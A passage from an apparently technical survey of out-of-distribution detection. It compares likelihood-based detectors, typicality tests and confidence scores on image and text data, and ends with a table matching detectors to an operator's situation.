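Plain likelihood detected noise very well but gave high likelihoods to blurred images and images with changed colours. It does much worse on the ImageNet200 set because that set has fewer kinds of noise. Measuring distance in both directions helps in all these cases, but the paper doesn't test the likelihood term alone, so the improvement could come from either term or their combination.

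Even the best combination is unreliable when testing images one at a time. With CovariateFlow on CIFAR-10, a threshold that catches 95% of the corrupted images also flags about 62% of the clean ones. If a faulty camera affects every picture it takes, testing batches of its images should work much better.

### Text

Text classifiers' confidence scores are poor at detecting unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model that others had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar examples, four confidence scores failed to flag 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions. They missed 83% to 88% of pairs based on Wikipedia questions, according to the paper's table, although its main text gives a figure above 92%. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the caption pairs involve the same task and BART may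 well judge them correctly.

Likelihoods of text features are a modest improvement at best. Kim and colleagues' flows reached AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.76 on features of news articles and product reviews. Barkley and colleagues did considerably better with features from a newer and larger language model.

An operator could also apply the typicality test to a language model's likelihoods, but would have to allow for length. The log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model predicts one by one, so comparing raw sums would mostly flag very long and very short texts. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but the averages still vary more for short texts, so short and long texts need separate thresholds. Repetitive text is easy to predict and would get an unusually high likelihood, like the uniform grey image, which is a reason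 to flag unusually high averages as well as low ones.

### A guide to the choice

In the table below, a far shift is an obvious change of source, such as house numbers among photographs of animals, and a near shift is a subtle one, such as new classes of similar objects.

| What the operator has | Detector to try | Single inputs or batches | Near or far shift | Computation per input | What to check first |
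|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generative model, and data that arrive in groups from one source | Typicality test | Batches of ten or more | Far; near shifts may need hundreds of inputs | One likelihood | False alarms on fresh ordinary batches; whether plausible faults move the average |
| A generative model, and separate decisions for each input | DoSE or SITN | Single | Mostly far | One pass through the model, plus simple statistics | Detection of both smoothed and noisy inputs |
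| A table with fewer than about 100 features | Likelihood threshold | Single | Depends on the dataset | One likelihood, from a small flow | Whether any known anomalies score above the average |
| Representative examples of outliers | Classifier between ordinary inputs and outliers | Single | Both, if the examples are representative | One pass through a classifier | Detection of a kind of outlier left out of training |
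| A classifier with class labels | Softmax probability, alongside an OOD detector | Single | Unreliable for both | Almost none | Whether low confidence predicts mistakes on ordinary data |
| A large pretrained network | Mahalanobis distance | Single | Both, with suitable features | One pass through the network | Outliers that the network can't have seen in pretraining |
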